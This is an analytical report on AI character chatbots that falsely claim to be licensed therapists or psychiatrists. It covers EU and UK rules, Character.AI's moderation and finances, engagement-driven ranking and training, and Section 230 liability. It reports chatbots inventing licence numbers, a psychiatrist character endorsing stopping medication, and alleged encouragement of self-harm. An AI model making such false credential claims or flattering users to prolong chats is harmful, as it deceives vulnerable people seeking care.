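Dr Mara's public listing fits these rules fairly well because, as with a post, her creator supplied it and strangers can read it. Her replies fit less well because the model writes them in a private chat, and the Act's hosting rules concern information that users provide. Figueiredo and Brandstätter (2025), in *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes*, described chatbots as in a "regulatory grey zone" under EU and UK law. The duty to answer illegal-content notices would also apply only if a user showed that a false licence claim is illegal,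 rather than just a breach of the platform's terms.

The main change in 2026 concerned ChatGPT, a general assistant. Schumacher (2026) reported in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* that on 31 August the European Commission made it the first AI chatbot subject to the Act's stricter rules for services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Character.AI has about 20 million monthly users worldwide, well below that threshold.

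The company's own terms offer users much less than the Act does. They let the company restrict content or delete an account on its own judgment, without proof of a specific violation, according to ConductAtlas' *Content Moderation and Account Termination*. ConductAtlas found no appeal procedure on the company's Safety Center page, although one may exist elsewhere.

### What British law requires

In its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024), Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, said that the Online Safety Act covers services that let users create chatbots and make them available to others. It also said that any text these "user chatbots" create is "user-generated content". Ofcom cited characters based on Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey as one of its reasons for writing.

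On this reading, Dr Mara's reply counts as user content even though no user typed it. The platform must assess the risk of illegal content, remove it quickly once identified, and offer easy-to-use reporting and complaints procedures. By contrast, Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that the Act doesn't cover a chatbot that only lets people talk to it, doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and can't produce pornography.

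But the Act's main duties concern illegal content and content harmful to children. An adult's complaint about Dr Mara would have to involve an offence such as fraud. Fraud requires dishonesty, which is hard to attribute to anyone when the model generated the false licence. Under Ofcom's reading, the user therefore has access to a complaints procedure, but the complaint may not succeed.

Parliament has since tightened the law with the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026 and requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of being notified, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). The Act also creates an offence of developing or offering chatbots that generate certain prohibited content, and lets ministers make rules on illegal AI-generated content, as the law firm Clyde & Co explains. Much of the detail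 will come in later regulations, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*. These changes target illegal material, so they help with Dr Mara only if her claim is illegal.

Enforcement is also uneven. Mondaq reported that Ofcom opened investigations in early 2026 into X, over its chatbot Grok, and into Novi, which runs Joi.com. But an expert told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) that small companion platforms were "slipping through the cracks". Some of these platforms had been recruiting teenagers whom Character.AI had barred from its chats.

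### Nobody publishes a count of removed characters

No character platform appears to publish a transparency report that counts the characters it removes. Other AI companies publish moderation reports, including OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026).

The nearest substitute is the information four companies gave eSafety about July to September 2025. The table shows how many user reports Character.AI and Chai confirmed as breaches of their terms, and how many staff worked on safety.

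| | Character.AI | Chai |
|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 3,164 | 504 |
| Child sexual exploitation and abuse | 1,527 | 8 |
| Self-harm | 642 | 28 |
| Trust and safety staff | 37 | 6.5 |

Character.AI's figures come to 5,333 confirmed reports, or about 58 a day. They don't show how many reports the company rejected or how many characters it removed. They include no figure for false credentials, because the regulator, eSafety, asked about other harms to children. eSafety also didn't verify the companies' answers.

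Only 16 of Character.AI's 37 safety staff were moderators. The company said in March 2025 that users made "hundreds of thousands" of new characters a day. That figure must include many private or short-lived characters, since 200,000 a day would add up to 18 million in three months. At 200,000 a day, each moderator would have had 12,500 new characters to review daily, in addition to any user reports.

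## How engagement rewards characters that break the rules

Character.AI's 16 moderators could not have read every new character, but most characters have few users. The harm done by characters that falsely claim to be licensed depends largely on which ones people find, and the platform's search results and recommendations help determine that.

Platforms tend to favour characters that are already popular. When users chat with a character, its interaction count rises, the platform shows it to more people, and other creators copy it. A character that claims a professional licence can spread this way even if nobody at the company wants it to, as long as the claim attracts users or keeps them talking.

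### From one chat to the next

In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America found that both Character.AI and Meta advertised certain popular characters to first-time visitors. On Character.AI, creators could also add tags that made a character easier to find in search.

A small advantage in engagement can grow each week. Suppose a platform shows characters to new users in proportion to the messages each one received the week before. Dr Mara, who falsely claims to be a licensed therapist, and an honest therapist character start with equal numbers of users, but the claim keeps Dr Mara's users talking for 24 messages instead of 20. In week n, Dr Mara receives 1.2ⁿ times as many messages as the honest character, which is about six times as many by week ten. Real rankings probably use several signals, so the gap would likely grow more slowly.

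Character.AI also tries to bring users back after they leave. During tests for the Consumer Federation of America's 2026 report, the company sent emails with the subject line "Therapy bot sent you a message". The emails linked to the old chat, where a new message was waiting. A user with depression might mistake these messages for a therapist's concern.

Characters other than therapists also benefit. According to the headline of an earlier Futurism article linked in *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* (Dupré, 2026), Character.AI was emailing underage users to recommend AI versions of school shooters.

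It is harder to show that creators copy successful characters. Both platforms have several characters with names like "Therapist" and "Therapy", but creators could easily have chosen such obvious names independently.

### What creators and platforms earn

On Character.AI, the visible reward for creators is mostly status. Their usernames appear on their characters alongside public interaction counts, and other users can follow them. Some platforms have also offered money. When OpenAI opened its GPT Store, it announced a programme to pay US builders according to how much people used their GPTs. Under such a scheme, a creator whose therapist character tells users it is software could lose income if that shortens their chats.

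Character.AI earns money from subscriptions and advertising. Its subscribers get better memory, faster replies, newer models and chats without ads, according to Eom and colleagues.

Conversations also have value as training data. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation told the bankruptcy court in November 2026 that users' chats are built into Character.AI's models, as Rijo reported. Eom and colleagues describe a cycle in which people's disclosures improve the model, which then draws out more disclosures. A therapist character is well placed to draw them out because users expect to tell it private things.

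Meta also has an advertising reason to value such chats. According to the Consumer Federation of America, it has used the contents of conversations with its AI to target advertising since 16 December 2025. Meta has said that it excludes health from this targeting. If it does so reliably, that should limit the value of a therapy chat to advertisers.

For a young company, growth can be worth more than current revenue. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Character.AI raised $150 million in 2023 at a valuation of $1 billion. The investors were evidently paying for the audience's potential, since the investment equalled roughly 20 years of subscription revenue at the January 2024 rate of about $0.6 million a month.

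Kentucky's attorney general alleges that Character.AI designed its products to put engagement ahead of children's wellbeing. The state filed an unredacted version of its complaint in October 2026. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) takes its examples from chats and a user's email to the help centre. If accurate, these examples are evidence of dangerous replies, but they don't establish that the company knowingly accepted those replies for the sake of engagement.

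### How popular the therapists are

Therapist characters have attracted a lot of traffic. The table lists the counts from the Consumer Federation's two reports and whether each character's listing claimed a licence.

| Character and platform | Report date | Interactions | Licence claimed in listing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Therapist", Character.AI | June 2025 | 46 million | Yes |
| "Trauma therapist", Character.AI | June 2025 | Over 800,000 | Yes |
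| "Zoey", Character.AI | June 2025 | Over 33,000 | Yes |
| "therapy", Meta | June 2025 | 2 million | No |
| "therapist", Meta | June 2025 | 1.3 million | No |
| "Your virtual therapist", Meta | June 2025 | 952,000 | No |
| "Therapist bestie", Meta | June 2025 | 133,000 | No |
| "Therapist", by another creator, Character.AI | January 2026 | 7.3 million | No |
| "Therapy", Character.AI | January 2026 | 3.4 million | No |
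| "Therapist", described as "North", Character.AI | January 2026 | 1.3 million | Yes |

The largest count, 46 million, is about 63,000 times the median of 733 that Kieserman and colleagues found for Character.AI as a whole. It counts messages rather than users, and at 20 messages per chat it equals about 2.3 million chats. The counts also accumulate over a character's lifetime, so an old character can lead the list after people have stopped using it.

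Interactions are very unevenly distributed, even among therapist characters. Of the three whose taglines claimed a licence in June 2025, the most used had about 98% of the combined interactions. A platform could therefore have addressed most of the traffic to those three by correcting that one character.

It is less clear whether the false claim made that character popular. In January 2026, the character described as a licensed therapist had fewer interactions than the two listed above it, which made no such claim. Time on the platform, a simple name and early promotion could explain the differences just as well. A platform could test this by showing users the same character with and without the word "licensed" in its tagline.

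### Training models for longer conversations

Ranking affects which characters users meet. But if a company trains its model to keep people talking, every character that uses the model, even an unpopular one, will tend to prolong conversations.

Chai published an early experiment of this kind in 2023, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. Irvine and colleagues used signals from users' behaviour to train a second model to score possible replies. Chai's software generated several replies to each message and rejected the low-scoring ones. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, the method raised average conversation length by up to 70% and user retention by more than 30%. Because the signals came from behaviour, nobody had to judge whether a reply was true or good for the user.

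Chai's business grew in the following years. *Character.AI unit economics mismatch*, from the investment research site Sacra, puts Chai's revenue at about $40 million a year, from more than 10 million users. The experiment used a small model that is now obsolete, and its results don't show how much of the later growth came from this training.

Meta's project was larger and more recent. In week-long tests on real users, seven of the eight new models that Nie and colleagues deployed raised engagement, by up to 19.4% on their measure of engagement depth. These models also became better at following creators' instructions.

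Engagement training can cause harm even if it doesn't directly reward characters for claiming false licences. When a user asks Dr Mara for help with depression, the best reply might be that Dr Mara is software and the user should see a doctor. That could end the chat, so a system that rewards long conversations would give the reply a low score. Agreeing with the user is less likely to end the chat. In the Consumer Federation's tests, a psychiatrist character told a researcher who wanted to stop taking Prozac that "the risks are worth it".

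No one has shown that engagement training caused that reply, and models trained for other purposes also flatter their users. But a company can reduce the risk by leaving certain conversations out of the reward. If a user asks about a licence, medication or suicide, training should not reward the model for the length of the chat that follows.

### When removing a character pays

A simple model shows why a company might leave Dr Mara online. The company gains by removing a character when

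q × L + R > (1 − s) × E × v

where, over one year,

- q is the chance of a penalty that removal would avoid;
- L is the size of that penalty;
- R is the cost to the company's reputation of keeping the character;
- s is the share of conversations that would move to permitted characters;
- E is the number of conversations with the character;
- v is the company's margin on each conversation.

The left side is what the company gains by removing the character, and the right side is the business it loses. The table applies the model first to Dr Mara and then to all the platform's therapist characters that claim a licence. All the numbers are invented.

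| | Dr Mara alone | The whole category |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations, E | 200,000 | 100 million |
| Margin per conversation, v | 1 cent | 1 cent |
| Share that moves, s | 80% | 50% |
| Business lost, (1 − s) × E × v | $400 | $500,000 |
| Chance of a penalty avoided, q | 1 in 100,000 | 5% |
| Penalty, L | $20 million | $20 million |
| Reputation cost, R | $100 | $500,000 |
| Gain from removal, q × L + R | $300 | $1.5 million |
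| Better choice for the company | Keep | Remove |

Removing Dr Mara hardly reduces the company's legal risk, because an investigator who searches for "psychiatry" can choose another character. Removing every character in the category avoids most of that risk. A company that considers each character separately could therefore keep them all, even though it would make more money by removing the whole category.

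The category is also harder to replace than a single character. If Dr Mara disappears, most of her users can move to a permitted character that listens without claiming a licence. But users who specifically wanted a licensed therapist might leave the platform if every character that claims to be one disappears, which is why s falls from 80% to 50% in the example.

Whether the company would keep the whole category of characters depends heavily on v. At a margin of 4 cents, removing them would lose the company $2 million in business and gain it only $1.5 million, so it would keep them.

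The formula counts harm to users only when it leads to a penalty or bad publicity. If only one harmful case in 20 leads to a penalty, that penalty must be 20 times the harm for the company's expected cost to equal the harm to its users. A regulator can raise either the chance of a penalty or its size. Routine tests of therapist characters would raise q, which may be easier than winning very large penalties in court.

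### Did each conversation make money?

*Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) summarises a sworn declaration in Character.AI's bankruptcy papers by Colin Adams, the chief executive. Adams said the service had about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of 120 minutes a day on it.

| | Earlier month | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | $0.6 million (January 2024) | $2.8 million |
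| Advertising | $0.5 million (July 2025) | $2.5 million |
| Revenue from both | – | $5.3 million |
| Operating loss | – | About $8–9 million a month |

Revenue of $5.3 million and a loss of $8–9 million imply costs of about $13–14 million a month. Rijo reports that computing made up 45% of costs. If that share held in August, computing cost roughly $6.0–6.4 million, more than the company's revenue. The company would then have been losing 6 to 9 cents per user each month before paying staff or lawyers.

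Legal trouble made things worse, but Koebler reports that the company's own filings describe a business that would have been unsustainable even without it. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) notes that computing costs rise with every conversation. More engagement was therefore not an easy way to fix the company's finances.

If v is negative, the right side of the formula is also negative, so removing Dr Mara saves money even with no risk of a penalty. Why would a company keep her in that case?

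Growth is the most likely reason. A company can lose money on each conversation and still benefit if a larger audience brings in new investment or a better sale price. The formula's v should then include the expected value of that growth as well as the cash margin. This strategy worked for Character.AI in 2023 and perhaps in 2024, when Google paid a reported $2.7 billion for a licence to its technology and rehired its founders. It worked much less well once lawsuits and regulators deterred investors.

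Users also vary widely around the average. In December 2024 the service had about 139,000 paying subscribers, less than 1% of its roughly 20 million monthly users. Someone who subscribes to keep talking to Dr Mara may be profitable, while a free user who chats for two hours a day probably isn't. If therapist characters attract loyal subscribers, removing them could hurt a company that loses money overall. Character.AI probably has the records to check this.

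Some computing costs don't fall when one character disappears. A company that has already rented its servers for the month saves little by having fewer conversations, so it may make money on an additional chat even if it loses money on the average one.

Advertising has tied Character.AI's income more closely to the time people spend in chats. A subscriber pays the same fee however long they chat, but each extra hour from a free user gives the company more chances to show ads. By August 2026 ads provided 47% of its revenue, up from nothing before mid-2025.

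Other character platforms may have a positive v even though Character.AI loses money. On Sacra's figures, Chai earned about $4 per user a year. Character.AI's August revenue works out to about $5.30 per user a year, so any advantage Chai has is in its costs. Sacra attributes part of Chai's success to smaller, cheaper models. It also reports that Character.AI halved its cost per token in January 2026. Another cut of that size, with revenue unchanged, would have brought Character.AI's computing costs below its revenue. A company whose revenue exceeds its computing costs has more to lose by removing Dr Mara.

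### The ban on open-ended chat for under-18s

Character.AI has given up a large group of users once before. After several families sued over teenagers' deaths or injuries, it began limiting under-18s' access to open-ended chat in October 2025. The Consumer Federation of America dates the ban to 25 November.

State attorneys general cited 2.1 million US accounts whose owners had declared an age under 18, according to *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026). According to Dupré, minors made up at least 2.1 million, or at least 10%, of the about 21 million users whose data was up for sale. The true share could be higher because children can give a false age.

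Usage seems to have fallen by more than that. The company reported about 20 million monthly users before the ban and 12 million in its bankruptcy declaration, a drop of 40%. But the declaration doesn't date the 12 million figure, so some or all of the fall could have come before the ban. Other changes may also have driven adults away. 404 Media's *Lobotomized Character AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes more ads, new filters, age checks and the replacement of models that users liked with one that a user called "lobotomized".

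The ban didn't stop revenue from growing over the same period. Monthly advertising income grew fivefold between July 2025 and August 2026, and subscription income was also much higher than in early 2024. This doesn't show that the ban helped, because the company had only just introduced ads and was spending more on marketing.

The removal model helps explain the decision. Suppose minors accounted for 10% of both revenue and computing costs. At August 2026 levels, losing them would reduce Character.AI's revenue by about $0.5 million a month and its computing costs by about $0.6 million, so the company would lose engagement but not profit. Teenagers probably paid less than adults, which would make the saving larger relative to the lost revenue. After the lawsuits, the company could also no longer ignore q and L.

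The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports the states' warning that the limits on minors are voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them. If the buyer runs cheaper models, each teenager's chats could become profitable, and the company would again be tempted to allow them.

### Pressure from other companies

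Character platforms depend on Apple and Google, whose stores distribute their apps. If either company removed an app after a scandal, the platform would lose new users for all its characters, including the harmless ones. That threat gives the platform a reason to act on a whole category of characters, but app reviewers are no more likely than the platform's own moderators to see a character claim a false licence in a private chat.

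Payment companies have similar power. In July 2025 Valve removed some adult games from its Steam store after payment companies objected to them. A platform that sells subscriptions would have to take such an objection seriously. The Steam case was about sexual content, though, and payment companies may care much less about invented medical licences.

Advertisers had gained influence over Character.AI by 2026. In March it signed a revised deal with what Adams called a leading online advertising provider, and ads soon made up nearly half its revenue. A provider that didn't want its clients' ads next to a fake psychiatrist could have insisted on changes. But the same deal also gave Character.AI a reason to lengthen its chats.

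Insurers can charge more to cover a risk or refuse to cover it. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers, including AIG, had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies. An exclusion makes a platform pay more of L itself, which should make it more careful. An insurer that keeps covering the risk could do more good by asking for test results on therapist characters before setting the premium.

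Investors probably put the most pressure on Character.AI. It needed new money every month to cover its losses, and Rijo's account of the declaration suggests that the legal and regulatory trouble frightened investors away. A profitable company such as Meta doesn't need new money to cover losses, and it can withstand the damage to its reputation from one bad character far more easily than a start-up can.

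### Changing what the platform rewards

The most useful change would be to remove characters that pose as professionals from recommendations and popularity rankings. Users who already know Dr Mara could still open the chat, so this would affect them less than deleting the character. A search for "therapist" could return characters that have passed the licence test, along with information about real services. Because traffic is concentrated, even a small team could review the characters at the top of those results.

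A platform should exclude a character from the ranking after any confirmed false claim until the platform has fixed the cause. Lowering the character's score in proportion to its false answers would be too weak. Suppose the platform multiplied each character's interaction count by the share of test chats in which it answered honestly. A character with 46 million interactions that answered honestly in four out of five chats would still score 36.8 million, well ahead of an always honest rival with 7.3 million.

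Some creators would get back into the ordinary rankings by dropping "therapist" from the listing, but their characters would at least stop attracting people who search for a professional.

The platform should also stop sending follow-up emails from these characters. A user who has left a chat about depression may have gone to find better help, and an email that seems to come from a therapist could draw them back. The platform would lose a few conversations, which may not have been profitable given Character.AI's margins.

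Hiding interaction counts is a weaker remedy. A user who sees 46 million interactions may assume that so many people can't all be wrong, and hiding the number removes that false reassurance, along with some of the creator's status. But the platform can still rank characters by the hidden counts, and researchers would lose one of the few public measures of how much traffic a dangerous character gets. A platform that hides the counts from users should still give them to researchers and regulators.

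Withholding rewards from creators makes sense when the creator wrote the false claim, especially if the platform pays creators by engagement. It would achieve little in Dr Mara's case, because the platform's own model makes the false claim and the platform earns money from the same conversations.

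## Whether Section 230 covers what a character says

Section 230, a 1996 US law, shields online services from liability for what other people post. It may also protect a platform that earns money from Dr Mara's conversations. Suppose a user follows Dr Mara's advice about medication, is harmed, and sues the platform over the false licence. The platform could invoke Section 230, and if the law covers the character's reply, the claim fails, even if the platform knew that its characters sometimes invented licences.

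Section 230 clearly protects a platform when a person posts a false claim to be a psychiatrist. Whether it covers a character's reply is less clear because the platform's own model writes the reply, and no US court seems to have ruled on the question yet.

### The statute

Kozinski (2008), in *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC*, traces Section 230 to a New York case against Prodigy, an early online service. The court held Prodigy responsible for a libellous message because the service had deleted other messages for bad taste. CompuServe, which had no chance to review what it carried, had escaped liability in a similar case. The rulings made it safer for a service to moderate nothing, and Congress passed Section 230 to change that.

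Under Section 230(c)(1), as quoted in the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), no provider or user of an online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of "information provided by another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. A statement can have several such providers, and a company that is one of them has no Section 230 protection for that statement.

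In Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools*, the lawyer Jess Miers sets out the test that courts usually apply. The defendant has to show that:

1. it is an "interactive computer service", which covers almost any website or app;
2. the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of the information;
3. someone else created the information.

A character platform easily meets the first requirement. Whether it meets the second depends on what the user says the company did wrong. Section 230 bars the claim if the company could have met its legal duty only by monitoring other people's content. It would therefore bar a complaint that Character.AI should have removed Dr Mara's tagline. A complaint that the company's own model shouldn't invent licences is different if the model's words are the company's own, which is the question under the third requirement.

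Section 230 has exceptions for federal crimes, intellectual property and a few other subjects, but none for state consumer or licensing law. A state that sues a platform, as Pennsylvania did, could therefore face the same defence as an injured user who sues.

### Menus and a comment box

Kozinski's opinion in the Roommates.com case is still the main guide to when a service has helped create content. The site matched people who had spare rooms with people who needed one. Members had to state their sex, their sexual orientation, whether they would bring children, and what they would accept in a housemate. The site provided menus of answers and an empty box for "Additional Comments". Two fair housing groups sued, arguing that the site broke laws against housing discrimination.

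The court treated the parts of the site differently. The company had no protection for asking the questions, because it had written them. It also lost protection for the answers on members' profiles, because although members picked the answers, the company supplied the choices and required members to answer before joining. It lost protection for its search and email systems too, because they used the same answers to hide listings from people.

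The company kept its Section 230 protection for the comment box, even though some members wrote openly discriminatory things in it, because it published the comments as written and hadn't asked for discriminatory ones.

Lawyers call the rule behind these results material contribution. A service develops content, in the legal sense, by "materially contributing to its alleged unlawfulness". Sorting or tidying the content isn't enough. In Kozinski's example, a website operator who corrects the spelling in a user's message keeps the protection, but one who deletes "not" from a message that someone "did not steal the artwork" loses it, because the edit creates the libel.

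The opinion also explains an older case, Carafano v. Metrosplash.com, that resembles professional impersonation. A prankster made a dating profile in the name of the actress Christianne Carafano and included her home address. The dating site was not liable because the prankster supplied the false content without the site's encouragement and against its policies.

The Roommates.com decision partly helps platforms, even though the company lost most of the case. Kozinski wrote that courts should resolve close cases in favour of immunity. Three of the 11 judges would have protected the profiles and the search system as well, and complained that the majority had not given online services a clear rule.

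### Dr Mara, layer by layer

Dr Mara's listing, greeting, replies and ranking come from different sources, so Section 230 may treat them differently.

| Layer | Example | Who supplied it | Does Section 230 protect the platform? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and description | "Psychiatrist" | Creator | Very likely |
| Greeting | "Hello, I'm Dr Mara. What brings you in today?" | Creator | Very likely, unless the model rewrote it |
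| Generated reply | "My licence number is PX20417" | The platform's model, after a user's question | Probably not |
| Ranking | Dr Mara comes first in a search for "psychiatrist" | The platform, using other people's activity | Depends on the court |

The name and description are much like the comment box, because Character.AI requires a name but doesn't ask for a profession or offer "licensed psychiatrist" in a menu. A user who sues because the company failed to spot the word "psychiatrist" is faulting it for not reviewing someone else's content, and that claim failed in Carafano. Section 230 doesn't protect the creator, who wrote the text.

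Meta's position is a little weaker because its software drafts some of this text. If a creator types "kind psychiatrist" and the software expands it to "licensed psychiatrist with ten years' experience", Meta has supplied the false credentials.

The same reasoning applies to the greeting. Showing the creator's sentence in a chat bubble under Dr Mara's name doesn't make it any more unlawful than it was on the form. A generated variation that only changes "Hello" to "Good evening" is like a spelling correction, but the comparison no longer holds if the variation adds "I'm a board-certified psychiatrist."

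If the reply about the licence is unlawful, it is because it states that Dr Mara has a licence, and that statement came only from the platform's model. An article on chatbot defamation in the Daily Journal argues that a company can't claim it merely remixed other people's information if the falsehood didn't exist in any form before the chatbot produced it, a description that fits PX20417 well.

Creators may also have a defence. Section 230 protects a "user" of an online service, which here includes creators, and Dr Mara's creator could argue that the platform provided the number. That seems right if the creator wrote only "psychiatrist". But if a court accepted this and also accepted that the platform hadn't provided the number, no one could be held responsible for it except the person who asked the question.

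Courts disagree most about ranking. In Force v. Facebook (2019) and Dyroff v. Ultimate Software (2019), two federal appeals courts protected companies whose software recommended users' content, as Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) explains. In Anderson v. TikTok (2024), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, refused to protect TikTok for recommending a "Blackout Challenge" video to a child. A complaint about Dr Mara's ranking would therefore have a better chance in a federal court in Pennsylvania than in California, where Dyroff applies.

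Massachusetts' highest court has also allowed a suit over Instagram's design to continue despite Section 230, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims*. The suit concerns features that allegedly induce compulsive use by children, rather than the choice of which posts to show.

Even Force and Dyroff fit character platforms imperfectly. Both cases were about recommending content that other people had written. When Character.AI promotes Dr Mara, it promotes a listing that a creator wrote and a conversation that its own model will generate. A user could argue that promoting the conversation is advertising for the company's own product. The same argument could apply to the company's follow-up emails, which no creator seems to have written.

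A court would have to assess each statement in a chat like Dr Mara's separately, because Section 230 can protect a website for some of its content and not for the rest.

### When the creator writes the lie

Now suppose the creator adds "Dr Mara claims to be licensed in Pennsylvania" to the Definition field. A user asks whether she is licensed, and the model generates a reply confirming that she is and including a licence number. The platform now has a much better argument that the falsehood came from a third party and that its software only put it into the character's voice, as an editor might fix the grammar of a letter.

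The user has a good answer. The creator's line, "claims to be licensed," is a stage direction that could belong to a comedy about an impostor, and it isn't false. The model turned it into a statement of fact, addressed to someone who wanted to know whether the character was licensed. The user never saw the creator's line, so only the model's false statement could have misled them.

Whether Section 230 protects the platform may depend on small differences in what the creator wrote. If the creator writes "I'm licensed in Pennsylvania, number PX20417" and the model repeats it word for word, the platform has done little more than display it. If the creator writes only "claims to be licensed" and the model makes up a number, the number is harder to classify. It makes the lie more convincing, but a law against false claims to a licence would already forbid the character from saying it is licensed,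 even without a number.

The Consumer Federation of America's "Trauma therapist" is at the other extreme. It claimed to have a licence even though its creator had expressly said it had none, which is very close to Kozinski's example of the deleted "not".

A platform's defence gets stronger as the creator's text gets more dishonest. This creates an odd incentive, because a company is legally safer when its model repeats a creator's lie than when the model makes one up. Meta trains its models to follow creators' instructions, which would help it argue that a creator was responsible but would also make a dishonest creator's fake doctor more consistent.

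The distinction is also hard for an injured user to prove, because only the platform can see all the text the model was given. At the start of a lawsuit, the user can do little more than allege that the claim originated with the model.

### Who provides a generated reply?

Former Representative Chris Cox and Senator Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230, have suggested that it doesn't cover generative AI. According to Reason, Cox thinks a service has immunity only if it didn't contribute to creating the content. His reading stays close to the statute's words "in whole or in part". The company trained and instructed the model that wrote Dr Mara's reply, so it is hard to say the company had no part in it.

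The two men's current views aren't law, and courts have to interpret the text that Congress passed. Courts have also refused to read that text in the most literal way. Kozinski pointed out that "develop", in its broadest sense, could cover just about anything a website does, leaving no protection. A court would probably add to Cox's test a requirement that the company contributed to what makes the reply unlawful. That requirement makes no difference if the AI invented a licence number, but it could matter if the character's creator typed the number in.

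Miers argues the opposite in an article published before the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in Gonzalez v. Google. Miers worked at the time for Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group. The article compares ChatGPT to a blank comment box, which is a neutral tool whatever people type into it, because ChatGPT also produces nothing until someone enters a prompt. Miers adds that OpenAI doesn't encourage unlawful prompts and tries to block them.

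Courts had already protected text that search engines assembled automatically. Miers cites O'Kroley v. Fastcase, on the short extracts Google shows under its results, and Obado v. Magedson, which extended the protection to suggested search terms. On this view, a chatbot also rearranges other people's material, either from the prompt or from its training data. Miers later told a reader in the article's comments that the rearranging argument wasn't the strongest and put more weight on the user's query.

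Miers also worries that without Section 230 protection, developers would have to anticipate every prompt that could cause harm, and people could bait a chatbot into an unlawful answer and then sue over it. Small developers would be least able to cope. Companies might even stop building safeguards, which is similar to the problem Congress saw in the Prodigy case.

A comment box is a poor comparison for Dr Mara. Roommates.com displayed what its members typed, whereas the false statement was in Dr Mara's answer to a user's question. Google's extracts came from web pages that other people had written, but PX20417 didn't come from anyone's page.

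Using other people's material doesn't always protect a company either. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) describes a case in which a court treated the data company LiveRamp as partly responsible for creating the dossiers on its marketplace. Goldman, a law professor, objects to the court's suggestion that merely "shaping" content is enough to lose protection. The objection has some force, because nearly every website shapes what people post.

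Miers' argument fits some characters better than it fits ChatGPT. A search query is a few words long, while a creator's script can run to many pages, though few creators write that much. If a reply closely follows a script that long, it is reasonable to treat the creator as the reply's main author.

Some lawyers look for a middle position. The law firm Crowell & Moring says the Section 230 defence weakens as a tool moves from hosting and organising users' content to generating new statements. Goldman, discussing a recent case about advertisements, suggests a similar distinction between new text and text that a model copies verbatim from a user or another source.

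Because language models paraphrase, the verbatim test would in practice deny protection for almost every reply. A model might turn "claims to be licensed" into a dozen different sentences, all of them new. The *Daily Journal* article's approach, which looks at where the falsehood came from, is fairer to the platform. But it requires a court to compare the reply with the definition and the rest of the prompt, so the court can rarely decide the matter at the start of a case.

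Matt Perault, the technology policy scholar whom Miers was answering, accepts that Section 230 doesn't protect ChatGPT, but he expects companies to offer their models much less widely if any prompt could lead to a long lawsuit. This is a serious concern for defamation, where a chatbot could say something false about any of billions of people. False claims to hold a licence are easier to manage because a platform knows in advance what to test for.

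Under all of these views except Miers', Section 230 does not cover the invented number in Dr Mara's reply. Most of the remaining disagreement is about replies that follow what a creator wrote.

### Four rulings on AI tools

The closest court decisions concern AI in advertising and content moderation. All four come from the federal trial court for Northern California.

| Case | What the company's software did | Ruling on Section 230 |
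|---|---|---|
| Forrest v. Meta (2024) | Allegedly optimised the look of scam ads | Didn't end the case |
| Ryan v. X (December 2024) | Moderated content | Protected X |
| Bouck v. Meta (March 2026) | Allegedly generated text and images for scam ads | Didn't protect Meta at that stage |
| Suddeth v. Meta (March 2026) | Allegedly spread scam ads more widely | Protected Meta |

Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, sued Meta over scam ads that used his image. The court accepted that optimising an ad's appearance to attract more engagement could contribute enough to the ad's illegality to defeat the Section 230 defence. It left how much Meta had contributed as a question of fact.

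Bouck went further and is the most useful precedent for Dr Mara. Investors alleged that fraudsters had used Facebook and Instagram ads to promote a cheap Chinese stock, and that Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool had generated new text and images from a scammer's basic message. The key passage, quoted in Goldman's *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, is the judge's response to the point that the idea came from the scammers: "that language is still the creation of Meta".

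The reasoning carries over easily from a scammer's ad to a reply from a creator's character. If anything, the user has a better case than the investors did, because the scammers wanted the ads to deceive people, while Dr Mara's creator may never have wanted her to claim a false licence.

The judge in Bouck was also unpersuaded by Meta's explanation that software, rather than a person, had reviewed the ads. He reasoned that Meta had chosen to use the software and couldn't then claim ignorance. That part of the ruling was about whether Meta had knowingly helped the fraud, but a character platform that relies on automated checks could face the same response. Goldman objects that the judge gave too little attention to the question of when a machine "knows" something.

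Bouck is a limited precedent. The judge had to assume that the investors' allegations were true, and other courts don't have to follow the ruling, as Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) notes. In June 2026 the same court dismissed the investors' case because a federal statute bars certain state-law suits over false statements that lead people to buy securities. The investors had got past Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped write the ads, but that argument made their case about Meta's own false statements, which brought it under the statute.

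Securities law won't affect a claim by Dr Mara's user, but any user who persuades a court that the character's words belong to the platform still has to find a law that makes the platform liable for them.

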